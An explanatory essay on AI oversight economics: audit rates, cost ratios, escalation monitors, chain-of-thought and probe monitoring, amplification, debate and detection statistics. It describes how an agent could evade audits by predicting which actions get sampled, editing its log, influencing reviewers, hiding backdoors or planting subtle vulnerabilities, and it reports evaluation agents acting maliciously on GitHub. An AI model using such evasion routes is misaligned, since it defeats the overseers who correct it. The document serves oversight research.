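# Auditing AI actions with far more compute than the AI used to take them

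## What it means to spend more on checking than on acting

An AI coding agent is a language model that can read a codebase, run commands and edit files. Given a bug report, it may produce a finished change, including tests, within minutes. To decide whether that change is safe to merge, a reviewer has to understand the code it touches, what the person who asked for it wanted, and whether the agent's tests really test anything. A careful reviewer also reads the record of the agent's session, command by command. Checking for a deliberately planted vulnerability takes even more work, because it can look like ordinary code. Reviewing a few minutes of the agent's work can take an engineer an afternoon, or hours of compute if other models do the reviewing.

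Checking every change that thoroughly would take too much compute. One answer is a check that uses little enough compute to run on everything. Other designs run a compute-heavy check on a small share of the system's actions, on the assumption that a few thorough checks accomplish more than many shallow ones.

### Cost ratio, audit rate and overhead

An *action* is the unit being checked, which can be an answer, a tool call (one use of an outside program), a code change or a whole agent session. Here it is mostly a code change. An *audit* is a check of one action, before or after it takes effect. The *overseer* is the person, model or combination of the two that carries out the audit, including any AI helpers. The *cost ratio*, r, is the cost of auditing one action divided by the cost of producing it. The *audit rate*, p, is the share of actions audited. *Overhead* is the total cost of auditing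 divided by the total cost of acting.

Suppose an agent takes N actions at a cost of c each, so that acting costs Nc. The overseer picks pN of them at random and spends rc on each, which comes to pN × rc. Dividing the second sum by the first leaves

overhead = p × r

At r = 100, auditing 1% of actions gives an overhead of 1: the audits cost as much as all the acting, and total compute doubles. Auditing 0.2% adds 20%. The same formula gives the audit rate that a fixed budget can buy. A company willing to add 20% to its bill can audit one action in 50 at r = 10, one in 500 at r = 100, and one in 5,000 at r = 1,000. (This assumes random picks. An overseer who prefers long, complicated actions will pay more than p × r suggests.)

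Overhead measures only how much compute auditing uses. How well auditing works depends on the *detection rate*, d, the chance that an audit recognises a bad action as bad, and on the *false-positive rate*, the share of harmless actions that an audit flags.

One commercial product already has a cost ratio above 1. Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, sells a service in which several agents read a pull request (a proposed code change) in parallel, each looking for a different class of problem. A further step then tests their findings against the code's actual behaviour. Anthropic's documentation, *Code Review*, puts the average review at 20 minutes and $15 to $25. The company reports average spending of around $13 per developer per active day on its coding agent, Claude Code, across enterprise customers, so one review can cost more than a developer's whole day of agent work. If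 that day yields four pull requests, r is about 6. This estimate is rough, because the two averages may cover different customers, and it is still far below 100. With human reviewers, r can reach 100, for example when an engineer at $100 an hour spends three hours checking a change that took $3 of compute.

### Spot audits, escalation and audited training samples

The simplest way to use a limited compute budget is to choose actions at random and audit each one thoroughly. The acting system cannot predict which actions the overseer will pick, and the results give a fair estimate of how often it takes actions that the audits can recognise as bad. These *spot audits* are poor at catching a one-off disaster. If an agent takes one catastrophic action in a year, a 1% random audit has at least a 99% chance of missing it.

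*Escalation* runs a small check on every action and passes the suspicious ones to a larger check. *Evaluating Offline Monitoring of Internal AI Agents*, from the AI governance research organisation GovAI, describes such a pipeline at frontier AI companies, in which separate models review transcripts of what the companies' own agents did and people examine whatever those models flag. As a fraction of the compute used to act, the overhead is the small check's compute plus the share of flagged actions times r. If the small check uses 1% as much compute as acting and flags one action in 1,000, and the larger check has r = 100, the overhead is 11%. If the small check flags one in 100, the overhead is 101%. Because nearly all actions are harmless, the small check's false-positive rate determines most of the overhead.

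The pipeline can't catch what the low-compute stage misses, because the high-compute stage only checks actions that the first stage flagged. One partial remedy is to spot-audit the actions that passed the first stage, which lets the overseer estimate how much it misses. GovAI raises a related complaint that Anthropic publishes how often its monitors flag synthetic attacks, which are transcripts written to contain the harm a misaligned AI might do, but not how often those transcripts reach a human reviewer. The two rates can differ because later filters can discard what an earlier stage flagged.

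Developers can also use audits before deployment, while training a model. Part of training is scoring samples of the model's behaviour and adjusting the model towards whatever scored well. Developers can score fewer samples and spend much more compute on each, an idea with roots in Paul Christiano's proposals in the 2010s for overseers with more resources than the system they train. The model then has to generalise from the audited samples to actions that nobody will audit. If it generalises badly, it will misbehave after deployment even though the scores were accurate.

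### The budget per action

"Scalable oversight" is the search for ways to judge an AI's actions that still work when the AI is very capable. People who write about it often imagine an AI whose actions have properties that humans can't understand. In *Scalable oversight as a quantitative rather than qualitative problem*, Buck Shlegeris (2024) accepts that this case matters but thinks another is more central. People could understand any particular action if they investigated it for long enough, but AIs will take too many actions for people to spend that long on each. So a developer has to set an oversight budget per action, such as a certain amount of human labour, and the size of that budget determines how subtle a bad action can be before the overseer misses it.

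"Understand" here means knowing enough to judge how good the AI's answer was, even if the overseer doesn't know the best answer. This narrower version of the claim comes from the discussion beneath the post, as does the coding agent example. For a maze-solving AI, it would be enough to check where the AI ended up and how fast it got there, without explaining each left turn.

Shlegeris concedes that the distinction between "too expensive" and "impossible" to check disappears for arbitrarily subtle actions, where checking one action would take more than the AI project's whole budget. His argument therefore depends on which systems are dangerous. He expects much of the risk to come from early systems that have transformative effects but are not that much smarter than people. He finds it implausible that a dangerous action by such a system would escape an investigation on which the project spent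 its whole budget, but very plausible that it would escape one on a realistic budget. This is a judgement, and the post reports no experiment to support it. Someone who expects the dangerous systems to be far beyond human understanding has less reason to care about the size of the budget.

The argument also applies to training. If larger models learn more from each example, the best way to train them by reinforcement learning might be to produce, in his words, "many fewer and much more expensive labels" than developers use today, where a label is the output of an audit, such as a score. He compares this to the situation of researchers who write jailbreaks, prompts that get a model to break its rules. Each jailbreak takes so long to write that the researchers cannot change the model and promptly test it on a fresh batch. He considers how to trade label quality against quantity as models grow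 an open question that deserves careful study.

### Too few audits, or audits that come too late

Shlegeris distinguishes two ways an oversight process of fixed quality can fall short. It can produce too few audits within the budget (low *throughput*), or deliver them too late to be useful (high *latency*).

A shortage of review capacity is visible in ordinary software companies. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at one mid-sized firm from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025 the firm's chief technology officer set a goal of using AI to double merged pull requests per engineer. By the end of the period, the number of pull requests was 3.1 times its early-2025 level and the number of reviewers was 1.5 times its earlier level, so each reviewer had about twice the load. The share of pull requests reviewed by any human fell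 from 89% to 68%. The share with a written human comment fell from about 39% to about 21%, while the share approved without comment stayed at around half. The median reviewer still wrote about three reviews with comments a month but gave roughly twice as many silent approvals. The share of pull requests reviewed by AI bots rose from about 19% to about 84%.

In effect, the firm cut its per-action budget. The share of pull requests that reversed an earlier change then declined slightly, and He and colleagues read this as evidence against a sudden drop in quality. They also caution that such measures miss defects, incidents and maintenance problems. The measure is even weaker for catching sabotage, because engineers only reverse a change after somebody has noticed a problem. The data also come from a single company that is unusually keen on AI.

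Figures from public code repositories are less certain. *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (2026) found signs of human participation in the review of only 15.9% of agent-written pull requests in popular repositories, though it notes that maintainers may look at a change without leaving a trace. *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (2026) found that the share of agent-written pull requests with no review fell from over 50% to roughly 12% by February 2026, close to the roughly 14% for human-written ones. The two results need not conflict, because the first study counts only human involvement and pools all pull requests, while the second averages over repositories so that the largest projects do not dominate. Neither measures how much effort went into each review, which is what matters most for a design that relies on putting far more effort into checking than into acting.

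Latency causes different problems from limited throughput. An agent that must wait for a verdict before each risky step sits idle, and training that updates a model as it goes works worse when the scores arrive late. At the firm that He and colleagues studied, pull requests labelled as AI-authored took about 20% longer from the first human review to merging than comparable ones. Spending more helps less with latency than with throughput, because a company can pay for a thousand 20-minute reviews at once, but each still takes 20 minutes. An agent that makes 200 tool calls in a row and waits 20 minutes after each would spend nearly three days waiting. Auditing the whole session at the end requires only one wait, but by then all 200 calls have gone through.

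### Before the action takes effect, or after

A *blocking* audit holds an action until the overseer clears it. An *after-the-fact* audit examines an action that has already taken effect, which GovAI calls offline monitoring, as opposed to real-time interception. By default, Anthropic's review service posts its findings as comments and never stops a merge, and a team that wants to block merges has to write its own rule based on the number of serious findings. According to Anthropic, a review that crashes or times out doesn't block a merge either, and once an organisation reaches its monthly spending cap, the service skips reviews and posts a notice, so merges continue without an audit.

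How much this matters depends on the harm. An engineer can reverse a bad merge, and a security team can revoke a leaked password if it hears of the leak before anyone uses it. Nobody can recall customer data that a stranger has copied, restore files that had no backup, or undo a break-in at another organisation. UK AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, met the last problem when agents it had deliberately given internet access for a cyber evaluation carried out malicious activity on the code-hosting platform GitHub. GitHub confirmed that some of this activity had broken its terms of service. The institute could notify GitHub and help remove what the agents had left behind, but by then the activity had reached a third party's systems.

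After-the-fact audits help mainly through the follow-up. Once an overseer finds one bad action, it can search the logs for others, withdraw the model or retrain it, which also helps with actions that nobody audited. A blocking spot audit without that follow-up does very little, because at an audit rate of 1% it stops at most about 1% of bad actions. It seems sensible to audit a high share of the small class of irreversible actions before they take effect, and to sample the rest later. Speed still matters for the later audits, because the agent keeps acting until someone reads the result. GovAI wants companies to publish figures that include the fraction of model outputs they monitor and the time between an attack and its detection.

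### What the overseer gets to read

An audit also depends on what evidence it has. The most obvious evidence is the AI's behaviour, such as its code, tool calls and final answer. A UK AISI study that drew on 25 expert interviews lists several other sources of evidence for oversight, two of which recur in research on audits that use a lot of compute.

A model's *chain of thought* is the reasoning text it writes before it answers or acts. An overseer can read it for signs of intent that the action alone would not reveal. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain of thought monitorability* reports that monitoring the chain of thought works far better than monitoring only actions and outputs, and that longer reasoning makes models easier to monitor. Longer reasoning complicates the compute ratio a little, because the model uses more compute to act but also gives the overseer more evidence. *Chain of Thought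 Monitorability* (2025), a joint paper by researchers at OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and other organisations, warns that the method misses some misbehaviour and that its usefulness may be fragile, depending on how developers train future models.

An *activation probe* is a small classifier that takes as input the numbers a model computes internally while producing each word. The model computes those numbers anyway, so the probe adds almost no cost and suits the cheap first stage of an escalation design. According to *Rogue AI Agents and the Call for White Box Monitoring*, a researcher's post that gives a second-hand account, OpenAI runs such classifiers on every token (roughly, a word or piece of a word) the model produces and passes worrying signals on for closer investigation. A companion post, *Rogue AI Agents*, asks whether probes catch anything that good monitoring of text and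 tool calls would miss. Even if they don't, a probe could still be worth using in an escalation design if it flags the same bad actions for less money than a model that reads every transcript.

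## The theoretical case for an overseer with a larger budget

An action here is a single decision by an AI, such as a trade, a tool call or a proposed code change. Much of the theory behind auditing actions with far more compute than the AI used comes from the essays of Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher. He suspected that many safety designs with "minor" inefficiencies would prove completely impractical, so he aimed for a modest overhead that would not grow with the difficulty of the task or the ability of the AI.

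### Counterfactual oversight

*Human in counterfactual loop*, an essay on Arbital, considers systems that trade assets or operate heavy machinery and would be much slower if a person had to approve every decision. Each time such a system needs feedback, it predicts what a person would say if consulted and immediately acts on that prediction. With a small random probability, say 0.001%, a person also receives the context and evaluates the case, perhaps long after the decision. The oversight is called "counterfactual" because a person is almost never consulted. When a person does evaluate a case, the verdict becomes training data that improves later predictions, and many similar systems can share it.

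If a company audits 0.001% of an AI system's decisions, a system that makes a million decisions a day generates ten audits a day. A company that accepts 20% overhead could then use 20,000 times as much compute on each audit as on each decision. For a decision that took one second of compute, that is about five and a half hours.

*Counterfactual oversight vs. training data*, also on Arbital, restates the design as a variant of supervised learning. Developers usually collect labelled examples, train a model on them and deploy it, and the cases it meets in deployment may drift away from the labelled ones. Under counterfactual oversight, any deployed decision can become a training example, and decisions are drawn for audit only after the system has made them. If the system can't predict which decisions will be drawn, the audited ones can't differ systematically from the rest. Good behaviour on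 the audited decisions therefore carries over to the others, which Christiano calls a formal guarantee.

The guarantee covers only typical behaviour. If the system above makes a catastrophic error once in ten million decisions, or once every ten days, an audit would examine one of these errors about once every 2,700 years.

Christiano holds that auditing adds no delay during operation, because no action waits for an evaluation. In another essay on Arbital, he explains that the slow deliberation only produces training data. Speed matters commercially. Tallinn and Ngo point out in *Automating supervision of AI delegates* that less supervised systems gain a speed advantage over closely supervised competitors, which has already happened to a limited extent in high-frequency trading. The audits still use p × r in compute while sampling continues.

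The design also depends heavily on prediction. If the system predicts its overseer well, every failure is either a wrong prediction or a mistake that the overseer would have made too. Christiano suggests that developers could test this in some settings by recording the context of a set of decisions, having people deliberate on them at length, and comparing how well the AI and a person under time pressure predict their conclusions. If the AI does better, using its prediction of what an overseer would decide after hours of thought may be preferable to having a real overseer decide in seconds.

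### How good the evaluation has to be

Training pushes the system towards actions that score well with the overseer. Call that score A, and call the action's real value V. Christiano's condition for the training to lose nothing is that, for every action and any evidence the system might have,

expected A, given the evidence = expected V, given the evidence

A system that maximises A then makes the same choices as one that maximises V. This condition is weaker than requiring a perfect overseer. A reviewer who misses bugs at random does limited damage because the model can't predict which bugs will be missed, but a reviewer who reliably skips test files will teach the model that it can get away with bad code there.

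The overseer's larger budget makes the condition plausible. Christiano imagines spending several hours evaluating a decision made in a minute, with hundreds of queries to AI assistants about as capable as the system that made it. Three hours would be 180 times as long as the decision took, not counting the assistants' work. The overseer may also be able to inspect the system's internal state. Christiano considers it realistic that such an overseer could notice everything relevant that the system noticed, but he says this isn't obvious and that the theory needed to make the argument precise does not exist.

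He also concludes that a safe AI only 10% as efficient as its unsafe rivals would be too slow to deploy but could still act as an overseer. Developers could use it to train an efficient system, as long as they consulted it rarely enough.

### The price in training

How rarely the overseer must audit depends on r, the ratio of its cost to that of the policy (the trained model that chooses the actions). Christiano's rule is that an overseer ten times as expensive as the policy has to evaluate less than a tenth as often. This keeps p, the fraction of actions audited, below 1/r and the overhead below 1. He thought society could probably cope with safe AI that cost 10% more, or even twice as much. At r = 10, a 10% increase allows audits of one action in 100, and a doubling allows one in 10.

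In *semi-supervised reinforcement learning*, the model receives the real score for only a few of its attempts but uses data from all of them. Christiano's simplest version starts with a cheap reward R that is available every time, such as how much money the agent earned. The overseer audits a random share p of actions, and for those the developer adds a correction of (A − R)/p. The average reward for an action is then

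R + p × (A − R)/p = A

Dividing by p makes up for the missing audits, so on average the model receives the overseer's score even though the overseer rarely looks. The cost is noise. For a given action, the variance of this reward is

(A − R)² × (1 − p)/p

which for small p is about (A − R)²/p. Halving the audit rate roughly doubles the variance.

Suppose that A is 0.9, R is 0.8 and the overseer audits 1% of actions. The standard deviation of the reward is then about 1, ten times the gap the correction is meant to close. Without R as a starting point, it would be about 9. Averaging over N comparable actions reduces the variance to about (A − R)²/(pN), where pN is the number of audits. A very low audit rate can therefore work in a large deployment, where it still yields thousands of audits, but fail in a small one.

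A better proxy for the overseer's score helps more than a higher audit rate. Christiano suggests training a second model to predict that score, using its prediction as the reward for every action, and correcting it with occasional audits. The audit rate can then be roughly as low as the predictor's root-mean-square error, so an error of 0.01 would call for auditing about one action in 100. A predictor with a low root-mean-square error can still make rare, large mistakes. If it is off by a full point on one action in a million and right on the rest, its root-mean-square error is only 0.001.

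The same arithmetic shows when expensive audits are worth having. Suppose that spending more on an audit only averages out a reviewer's random mistakes, so that their variance is s/r for some constant s. With the overhead fixed at b, the audit rate is b/r, and the variance of the corrected reward is roughly

((A − R)² × r + s)/b

This rises with r, so the company would do better to run many low-compute audits. High-compute audits are worthwhile only when low-compute ones make the same mistake every time, because repeating them then doesn't correct it. For example, a planted vulnerability may look like ordinary code to anyone who reads it quickly.

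Overseers can also get more from a limited budget by choosing which actions to audit. *Efficient feedback*, on Arbital, recommends concentrating on the cases likely to be most informative. The estimate stays unbiased if every action has some chance of being audited and the developer divides each correction by that action's chance. For a fixed number of audits, the noise is lowest when that chance is proportional to the expected size of the correction. However, a known preference makes audits more predictable, because a system could learn which kinds of action the overseer rarely audits.

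*Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, by Christiano, Leike and colleagues, provides early evidence that sparse feedback can train a model. People compared pairs of short stretches of an agent's behaviour. The agents learned Atari games and simulated robot movement from feedback on less than 1% of their interactions, without access to the reward function. The experiment supports a low p, but it gives little information about a high r because the judges were non-experts and could judge the tasks by watching.

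A critic in discussion with Christiano doubted that a model trained this way could compete. A model with a simple reward can search through many candidate actions and test each against it. If the reward comes from an overseer that uses ten times as much compute as the model, the model may have to use its capacity to approximate the overseer, and would test fewer candidates against a worse standard. Christiano responded that even a tenfold slowdown could be a small loss compared with giving up reinforcement learning altogether. His response leaves open what such a model would learn to do internally.

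### Amplification

If the acting model is the most capable one available, the developer can't use a better model as overseer. *Amplification* instead gives a person access to copies of the model. Hubinger (2020), in *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI*, uses Amp(M) to denote a person who answers a question with help from the model M.

To audit a code change, the person might ask one copy which user inputs can reach the new code, another whether the new tests fail when the fix is removed, and another whether the session log contains commands unrelated to the task. Each copy is only as capable as the model that wrote the change, but each has a narrower job, and together they spend far more effort checking the change than the model spent writing it. This is the basis for the claim that extra compute makes the overseer more capable than the model it judges.

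The copies can consult further copies, but the number of model runs grows quickly. If each consultation leads to ten more, two levels take 110 runs and three take 1,110. *Iterated* amplification keeps the number down by training M to imitate Amp(M), so that a single run gives roughly the answer that used to take a person and many copies. The developer then amplifies the new model and repeats the process. Hubinger adds that M can sometimes replace the person, especially where it is confident, which also saves human labour.

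Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei (2018), in *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts*, tried this in algorithmic environments. Their system learned complex behaviour efficiently with no external reward, by combining solutions to easier subproblems. Algorithmic tasks suit the method because they tend to break cleanly into smaller tasks, but deciding whether an engineer would have wanted a particular change may not break down that way.

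Hubinger also explains why a stronger overseer might not be enough. In his version of the scheme, the overseer is always at least as strong as the systems that M learned to imitate, but M can become stronger than those systems by finding a more compact way to do what they do. This is likely, because training is practical only if it achieves some compression of this kind. Even an overseer that remains stronger than M may miss deception if hiding it is easier than finding it, and Hubinger expects which is easier to depend on the overseer's tools for reading the model's internals.

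### Spending the compute on training the overseer

Amplification uses its extra compute on each audit. Jacob Steinhardt, a co-founder of the research organisation Transluce, wants to use more of it beforehand, to train specialist models. His September talk *Oversight Foundation Models* (Steinhardt, 2026) describes "oversight assistants", which are meant to understand other models and report back in terms people can act on. People might ask them whether a model has an objective it wouldn't disclose, or whether its chain of thought produced its answer.

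Steinhardt argues against relying on general-purpose helpers because they would become superhuman at oversight only when AI is superhuman in general, which is too late. Models also have uneven abilities, so some will be better at doing a task than at helping a person check it. Training models specifically for oversight could separate the two abilities, and Steinhardt thinks oversight suits this kind of training because problems are often hard to find but easy to confirm. For example, it takes a long search to construct a situation in which a coding assistant inserts malware, but the malware is easy to verify once it appears. Developers can therefore reward successful searches automatically and in large numbers.

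He supports this with a specialist model, built on a Llama model with 8 billion parameters, that describes what makes individual neurons in a neural network fire. Its descriptions predicted the neurons' real activity better than those of GPT-4, which was probably about ten times larger. This shows that a small specialist can beat a large generalist when answers can be checked automatically. Audits of actions often lack such a check, because the intent behind a suspicious code change isn't recorded anywhere.

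If the idea works, it changes the budget. With a one-off training cost F spread over N actions costing c each, the overhead becomes

p × r + F/(N × c)

A large deployment makes the second term small, and a small specialist lowers r. A reader responded to Steinhardt's argument by asking how to train such assistants for cases without an easy check, such as cheating on a coding task in a way that fools expert programmers. Steinhardt hopes that complicated properties will break down into simpler ones that can each be verified, and amplification depends on the same hope.

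### Debate and the judge's effort

Debate is meant to keep the judge's work small however hard the question is. In the version that Geoffrey Irving, Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed in 2018, two AI systems argue for opposing answers and a person decides who won. Amplification may have to work through a whole tree of subquestions, but debaters follow only one path down it, because each picks out the weakest step in the other's case and the argument narrows to that step. If every claim rests on ten others, there are 1,000 claims three levels down, and the judge has to rule on only one of them.

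In the original theory, the honest debater had an unrealistic amount of computing power. Jonah Brown-Cohen, Irving and Georgios Piliouras addressed this in 2023 with *doubly-efficient* debate, which is meant to limit the computation needed by both the honest debater and the judge. In their protocols, the honest debater can win with a number of steps that grows only polynomially with the size of the problem (as a fixed power of it), even if the dishonest debater uses exponentially many.

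These protocols reduce the person's effort, but the debaters still use compute. Since the overseer here includes its AI helpers, it can use much more compute to debate a one-minute decision than the AI used to make it. The two approaches differ mainly in who does the most demanding work, so a company short of reviewers but not of compute has reason to prefer debate.

Debate's theoretical advantage may not carry over to code, the kind of action that coding agents produce most. IAIFI, an institute for research on AI and physics, summarises a study of four oversight games in which only debate looked workable. Code auditing was among the games that looked much harder to make safe through oversight alone. IAIFI mentions success rates of around 10%, but warns that the numbers depend on the models and games chosen.

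Beth Barnes and Christiano described a deeper difficulty in 2020, which they called *obfuscated arguments*. A dishonest debater presents a long argument in which every step looks reasonable but the conclusion is false. The honest debater can tell that something is wrong but can't find where. Pointing at a random step doesn't help, because that step is probably fine. Suppose the argument has 1,000 independent steps, all of which must hold, and each is 99.9% likely to be true. The chance that they all hold is only 37%, although no single step deserves rejection. To the judge, this looks the same as a sound argument that the opponent refuses to concede.

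A larger compute budget helps if the flaw sits in one step and the overseer can check every step. It stops helping when the dishonest side can lengthen the argument faster than the overseer can read it. Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras have since proposed a partial solution, a protocol in which one side breaks a claim into smaller claims and the other estimates how likely each one is. An honest debater can then win with about as much compute as its opponent, provided that small changes in those estimates don't overturn the conclusion. The problem may not arise in some audits. For example, a reviewer who suspects a vulnerability can write a program that exploits it, and a working exploit shows that the vulnerability is real without a long argument.

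### What the model knew and the overseer does not

Even an overseer with a huge budget may lack information that the model had when it acted. To close this gap, the overseer must work out everything the agent knows about how good its action is, a task Christiano calls *informed oversight*. Taylor (2016) lists it among eight research topics and frames it as training a system to act in ways that help its overseer assess it accurately. *A Contextual-Bandit Oversight Game with Two-Sided Informational Asymmetry* (Tong, 2026) models a setting where the AI has private knowledge of the quality of the action it proposes and the human has private knowledge of what she wants.

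One of Christiano's examples is an agent asked to produce original art, because nobody can judge a painting's originality without knowing which other works went into it. Code can be even harder to audit. A program can multiply two large prime numbers in a fraction of a second, but no realistic amount of compute would let an overseer recover them from the product. An agent could build a backdoor that relies on knowing those primes, and an audit of the finished code might never expose it, even with a million times the agent's compute. An overseer with a record of the agent's intermediate steps could find it in a minute.

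An obvious remedy is to reward the model for explaining itself. Christiano considered scoring each action on the overseer's evaluation plus a measure of how informative the explanation was. Saunders points out in *Informed Oversight through Generalizing Explanations* that an honest explanation sometimes lowers the evaluation. If admitting a flaw lowers the evaluation by five points and the explanation earns two, training favours not mentioning it. Raising the bonus above five would fix that case, but a flawed action with a full confession would then score as well as a sound one.

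Christiano's more ambitious reply is an overseer that is better informed than the model by construction. *Towards formalizing universality* defines the property he wants, which is that a question-answering system knows more than any particular simpler computation. Suppose a trained model picks one action over another because the overseer would rate it higher. If the overseer knows everything the model knows, there is no reason to trust the model's private view over the overseer's rating. This follows from the definition, but it is unresolved whether amplification can produce such an overseer. That seems to depend on whether large enough teams of people can carry out arbitrarily complicated reasoning.

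Another critic pointed out that a model can fool an overseer without intending to. Training strengthens whatever scores well, including a line of thought that happens to trigger a flaw in the evaluation. An overseer that searches the model's thinking for a plan to deceive will find none. Dividing by the audit rate p makes a single accident of this kind worse, because at a rate of 0.1% one mistaken score enters training at 1,000 times its size. Someone in the same discussion suggested inspecting the model's earlier versions in sequence and retraining from just before the problem appeared. That requires an overseer that can recognise the problem at some stage of its growth.

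### Questions that more thinking does not settle

More thought isn't always enough to judge an action, because its effects may depend on later events. For example, whether a redesign will make software easier to maintain in three years depends on what the company does in that time, so a reviewer could study the change for a month and still have to guess.

Christiano answers that the overseer only has to judge outcomes as well as the agent can. If neither can predict an outcome, the overseer's honest guess does no harm, because the agent has no hidden knowledge that a more accurate score could draw out. An overseer who audits after the fact can also see the short-term results before scoring. When reviewers can't score one action consistently, they can often compare two directly, which avoids subtracting one large, unreliable estimate from another.

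Giving the overseer a larger budget works less well when the model has learned a pattern from data that nobody can reconstruct by reasoning. For example, the model may have seen enough software projects to predict which designs will age badly without being able to explain why. The overseer will then judge such actions less accurately than the model could predict their results, and training will discourage the model from using what it knows. The developer loses performance and has a reason to switch to a less careful reward.

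Eliezer Yudkowsky, a long-standing critic of the approach, has raised a related doubt about amplification. He imagines copies of an agent that each run for at most one day and start out knowing little mathematics, and asks how a team of them could invent advanced methods. Some understanding takes longer than a day to acquire and is hard to pass on in notes. This may be a minor concern for code review, since an experienced model starts with most of the background it needs, but it matters more if the action is a new piece of research.

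Disagreements about values are even harder to resolve. Two reviewers who know everything about a change that trades users' privacy for revenue can still score it differently. More deliberation may narrow their disagreement or sharpen it, and averaging their scores trains the model toward a judgment that neither reviewer defended.

### When the argument holds

The theory fits a system that makes many similar decisions, none of them disastrous alone. Routine code changes at a large company come close. There are enough of them for a 0.1% sample to supply useful training data, engineers can reverse most mistakes, and the session log records much of what the agent knew. The theory doesn't fit an action like deleting a production database, because the audit comes only after the action has gone through. At the same sampling rate, a small team whose agent makes 200 changes a month would wait an average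 of five months for each audit.

The developer also has to keep control of the process. Christiano notes that every form of oversight requires the system to cooperate. An agent that can predict which actions will be drawn for audit, edit its own log or influence the reviewer can evade the audit, however much compute the audit uses. He thinks the predictor adds only slightly to the ways human oversight can already fail.

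The overseer's extra compute must also reveal information that checks using less compute would reliably miss. None of these arguments establishes how fast the detection rate d rises with r. If d levels off at r = 5, an overseer that uses 100 times the action's compute gives up 95% of the audits it could have run, with no gain in detection.

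## Random audits: the mathematics, and field experiments on people

How much an overseer loses by auditing fewer actions depends partly on how many of them are bad. Even a tiny random sample will soon include a case if a model misbehaves thousands of times a day, but it will almost certainly miss the case if the model misbehaves only once. In the calculations here, an action is whatever unit the overseer draws at random, such as a code change or an agent session. In the field experiments on people, it is a village road project or a tax return.

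### The chance of at least one catch

To catch a bad action, the overseer has to draw it, with probability p, and then recognise it, with probability d. The chance of a catch is pd, so a bad action escapes with probability 1 − pd. If the outcomes are independent, k bad actions all escape with probability (1 − pd)^k, which leaves

chance of at least one catch = 1 − (1 − pd)^k

A 20% overhead at r = 100 allows an audit rate of 0.2%. At that rate, with perfect audits (d = 1), the AI would have to take about 347 bad actions for the overseer to have a 50% chance of catching at least one. At an audit rate of 5%, it would have to take 14.

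| Audit rate | Bad actions for an even chance, d = 1 | Bad actions for a 95% chance, d = 1 | Bad actions for an even chance, d = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2% | 347 | 1,497 | 693 |
| 1% | 69 | 299 | 139 |
| 5% | 14 | 59 | 28 |

When pd is small, there is an even chance of catching at least one bad action after roughly 0.7/(pd) of them, and a 95% chance after roughly 3/(pd). Only the product of p and d matters, so missing half of the bad actions examined has the same effect as auditing half as many actions.

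The formula also assumes that d is the same for every bad action. Suppose an overseer always recognises one kind of sabotage and never recognises another, and a model is equally likely to have learned either. The average detection rate is 0.5. With an audit rate of 5% and 59 bad actions, the formula with d = 0.5 gives a 78% chance of catching at least one. The real chance is about 48%, and it stays below 50% however many bad actions the model takes, because there is a 50% chance that the model learned the kind the overseer never recognises.

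The chance of catching sabotage also depends on whether the overseer samples whole sessions or individual tool calls. Suppose a sabotage attempt takes ten of the 200 tool calls in a session. Auditing 1% of sessions gives a 1% chance of drawing the attempt, while auditing 1% of all tool calls requires about as much reading and gives a nearly 10% chance of drawing at least one of the ten. However, a single call often looks harmless without the others. Sampling calls is better only if an auditor would recognize the sabotage from an isolated call at least a tenth as often as from the whole session.

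### What a clean record rules out

Suppose an overseer audits n random actions and finds nothing wrong. If the true share of bad actions is q and the audits are perfect, the chance of this is (1 − q)^n, or about e^(−qn), which falls to 5% when qn is about 3. After n clean random audits, the 95% upper bound on the rate of bad actions is therefore about 3/n, a result statisticians call the rule of three.

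After 10,000 clean audits, the bound is 0.03%. If the system took ten million actions in the period, about 3,000 of them could still be bad. With that many bad actions, 10,000 random audits would still find none about one time in twenty, so the audits alone can't rule it out. But 3,000 isn't the best guess, and someone with other grounds for trusting the model may reasonably believe the number is much lower.

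If an audit catches a bad action with probability d, the bound loosens to 3/(nd). At d = 0.5, the same clean record is consistent with up to about 6,000 bad actions. Developers can't estimate d from the clean record, because an overseer that recognises no bad actions also reports no problems. They have to measure it separately, for instance by planting known bad actions among the audited ones.

Finding one bad action in 10,000 audits, rather than none, raises the upper limit on bad actions only from about 3,000 per ten million to about 4,700. The finding matters much more for what investigators can learn from that case.

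The overseer can't reduce the bound to zero without auditing an impractically large share of the actions. If exactly one of N actions is bad, the overseer has to audit 95% of them to have a 95% chance of including it, whether N is a thousand or a billion.

The bound also applies only to actions that the overseer could have picked for audit. A clean record from January is weak evidence of how the model will behave after the developer retrains it in February, or when new customers give it different tasks. A company that updates its model every few weeks may never complete 10,000 audits of one version.

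### Why a risk-based selection isn't enough

Escalation directs audits to the actions most likely to be bad, as tax authorities do when they pick suspicious returns. Random audits seem wasteful by comparison, because nearly all of them are of harmless actions.

But the audits of suspicious actions can't reveal how much the selection misses. Take a million actions, of which a low-cost check flags 1,000. The overseer audits all of the flagged ones and finds 50 bad. This is compatible with 50 bad actions in total or with 5,000. Now let the overseer also audit 10,000 random actions from the 999,000 that the check passed, and find two bad ones. Scaling up gives about 200 missed bad actions, so the check caught roughly one in five. (The estimate is loose. With only two findings, a 95% interval for the number missed runs from about 24 to about 720.)

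If the random sample had turned up no bad actions, the check could still, by the rule of three, have missed up to about 300, and it might have caught only one in seven. When a company publishes only what it found in flagged cases, the public cannot estimate how many bad actions the check missed or what share it caught.

Random selection can also catch new kinds of misbehaviour. A risk score reflects the kinds that people have already thought of or that earlier audits found, so it may stay low if the model starts misbehaving in a new way. An action's chance of being randomly selected stays the same.

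The audit rate can still vary, say 20% for large payments and 0.1% for small ones, if the estimate weights each finding by one over its chance of selection.

### Deterrence

The calculations so far have used a fixed number of bad actions. But people change what they do when they expect an audit, which is the main reason economists have studied auditing.

In 1968, Gary Becker analysed crime as a gamble. An offender gains g from a bad action. If an audit draws and recognises it, the offender loses F. A rational agent who is indifferent to risk refrains when

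pdF > g

With perfect audits, F has to exceed 500 times the gain at an audit rate of 0.2%, and 20 times the gain at 5%. Since audits cost money and a fine costs the authority almost nothing, the cheapest policy in theory is to audit very rarely and set a very large fine.

In practice, people can't pay more than they have, and courts hesitate to ruin someone over a small offence. If every offence carries the same enormous penalty, an offender also has no reason to prefer a small one. False positives are a further problem. If audits flag harmless actions at a rate f, an honest agent also expects to lose pfF, and what deters is only the difference:

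p(d − f)F > g

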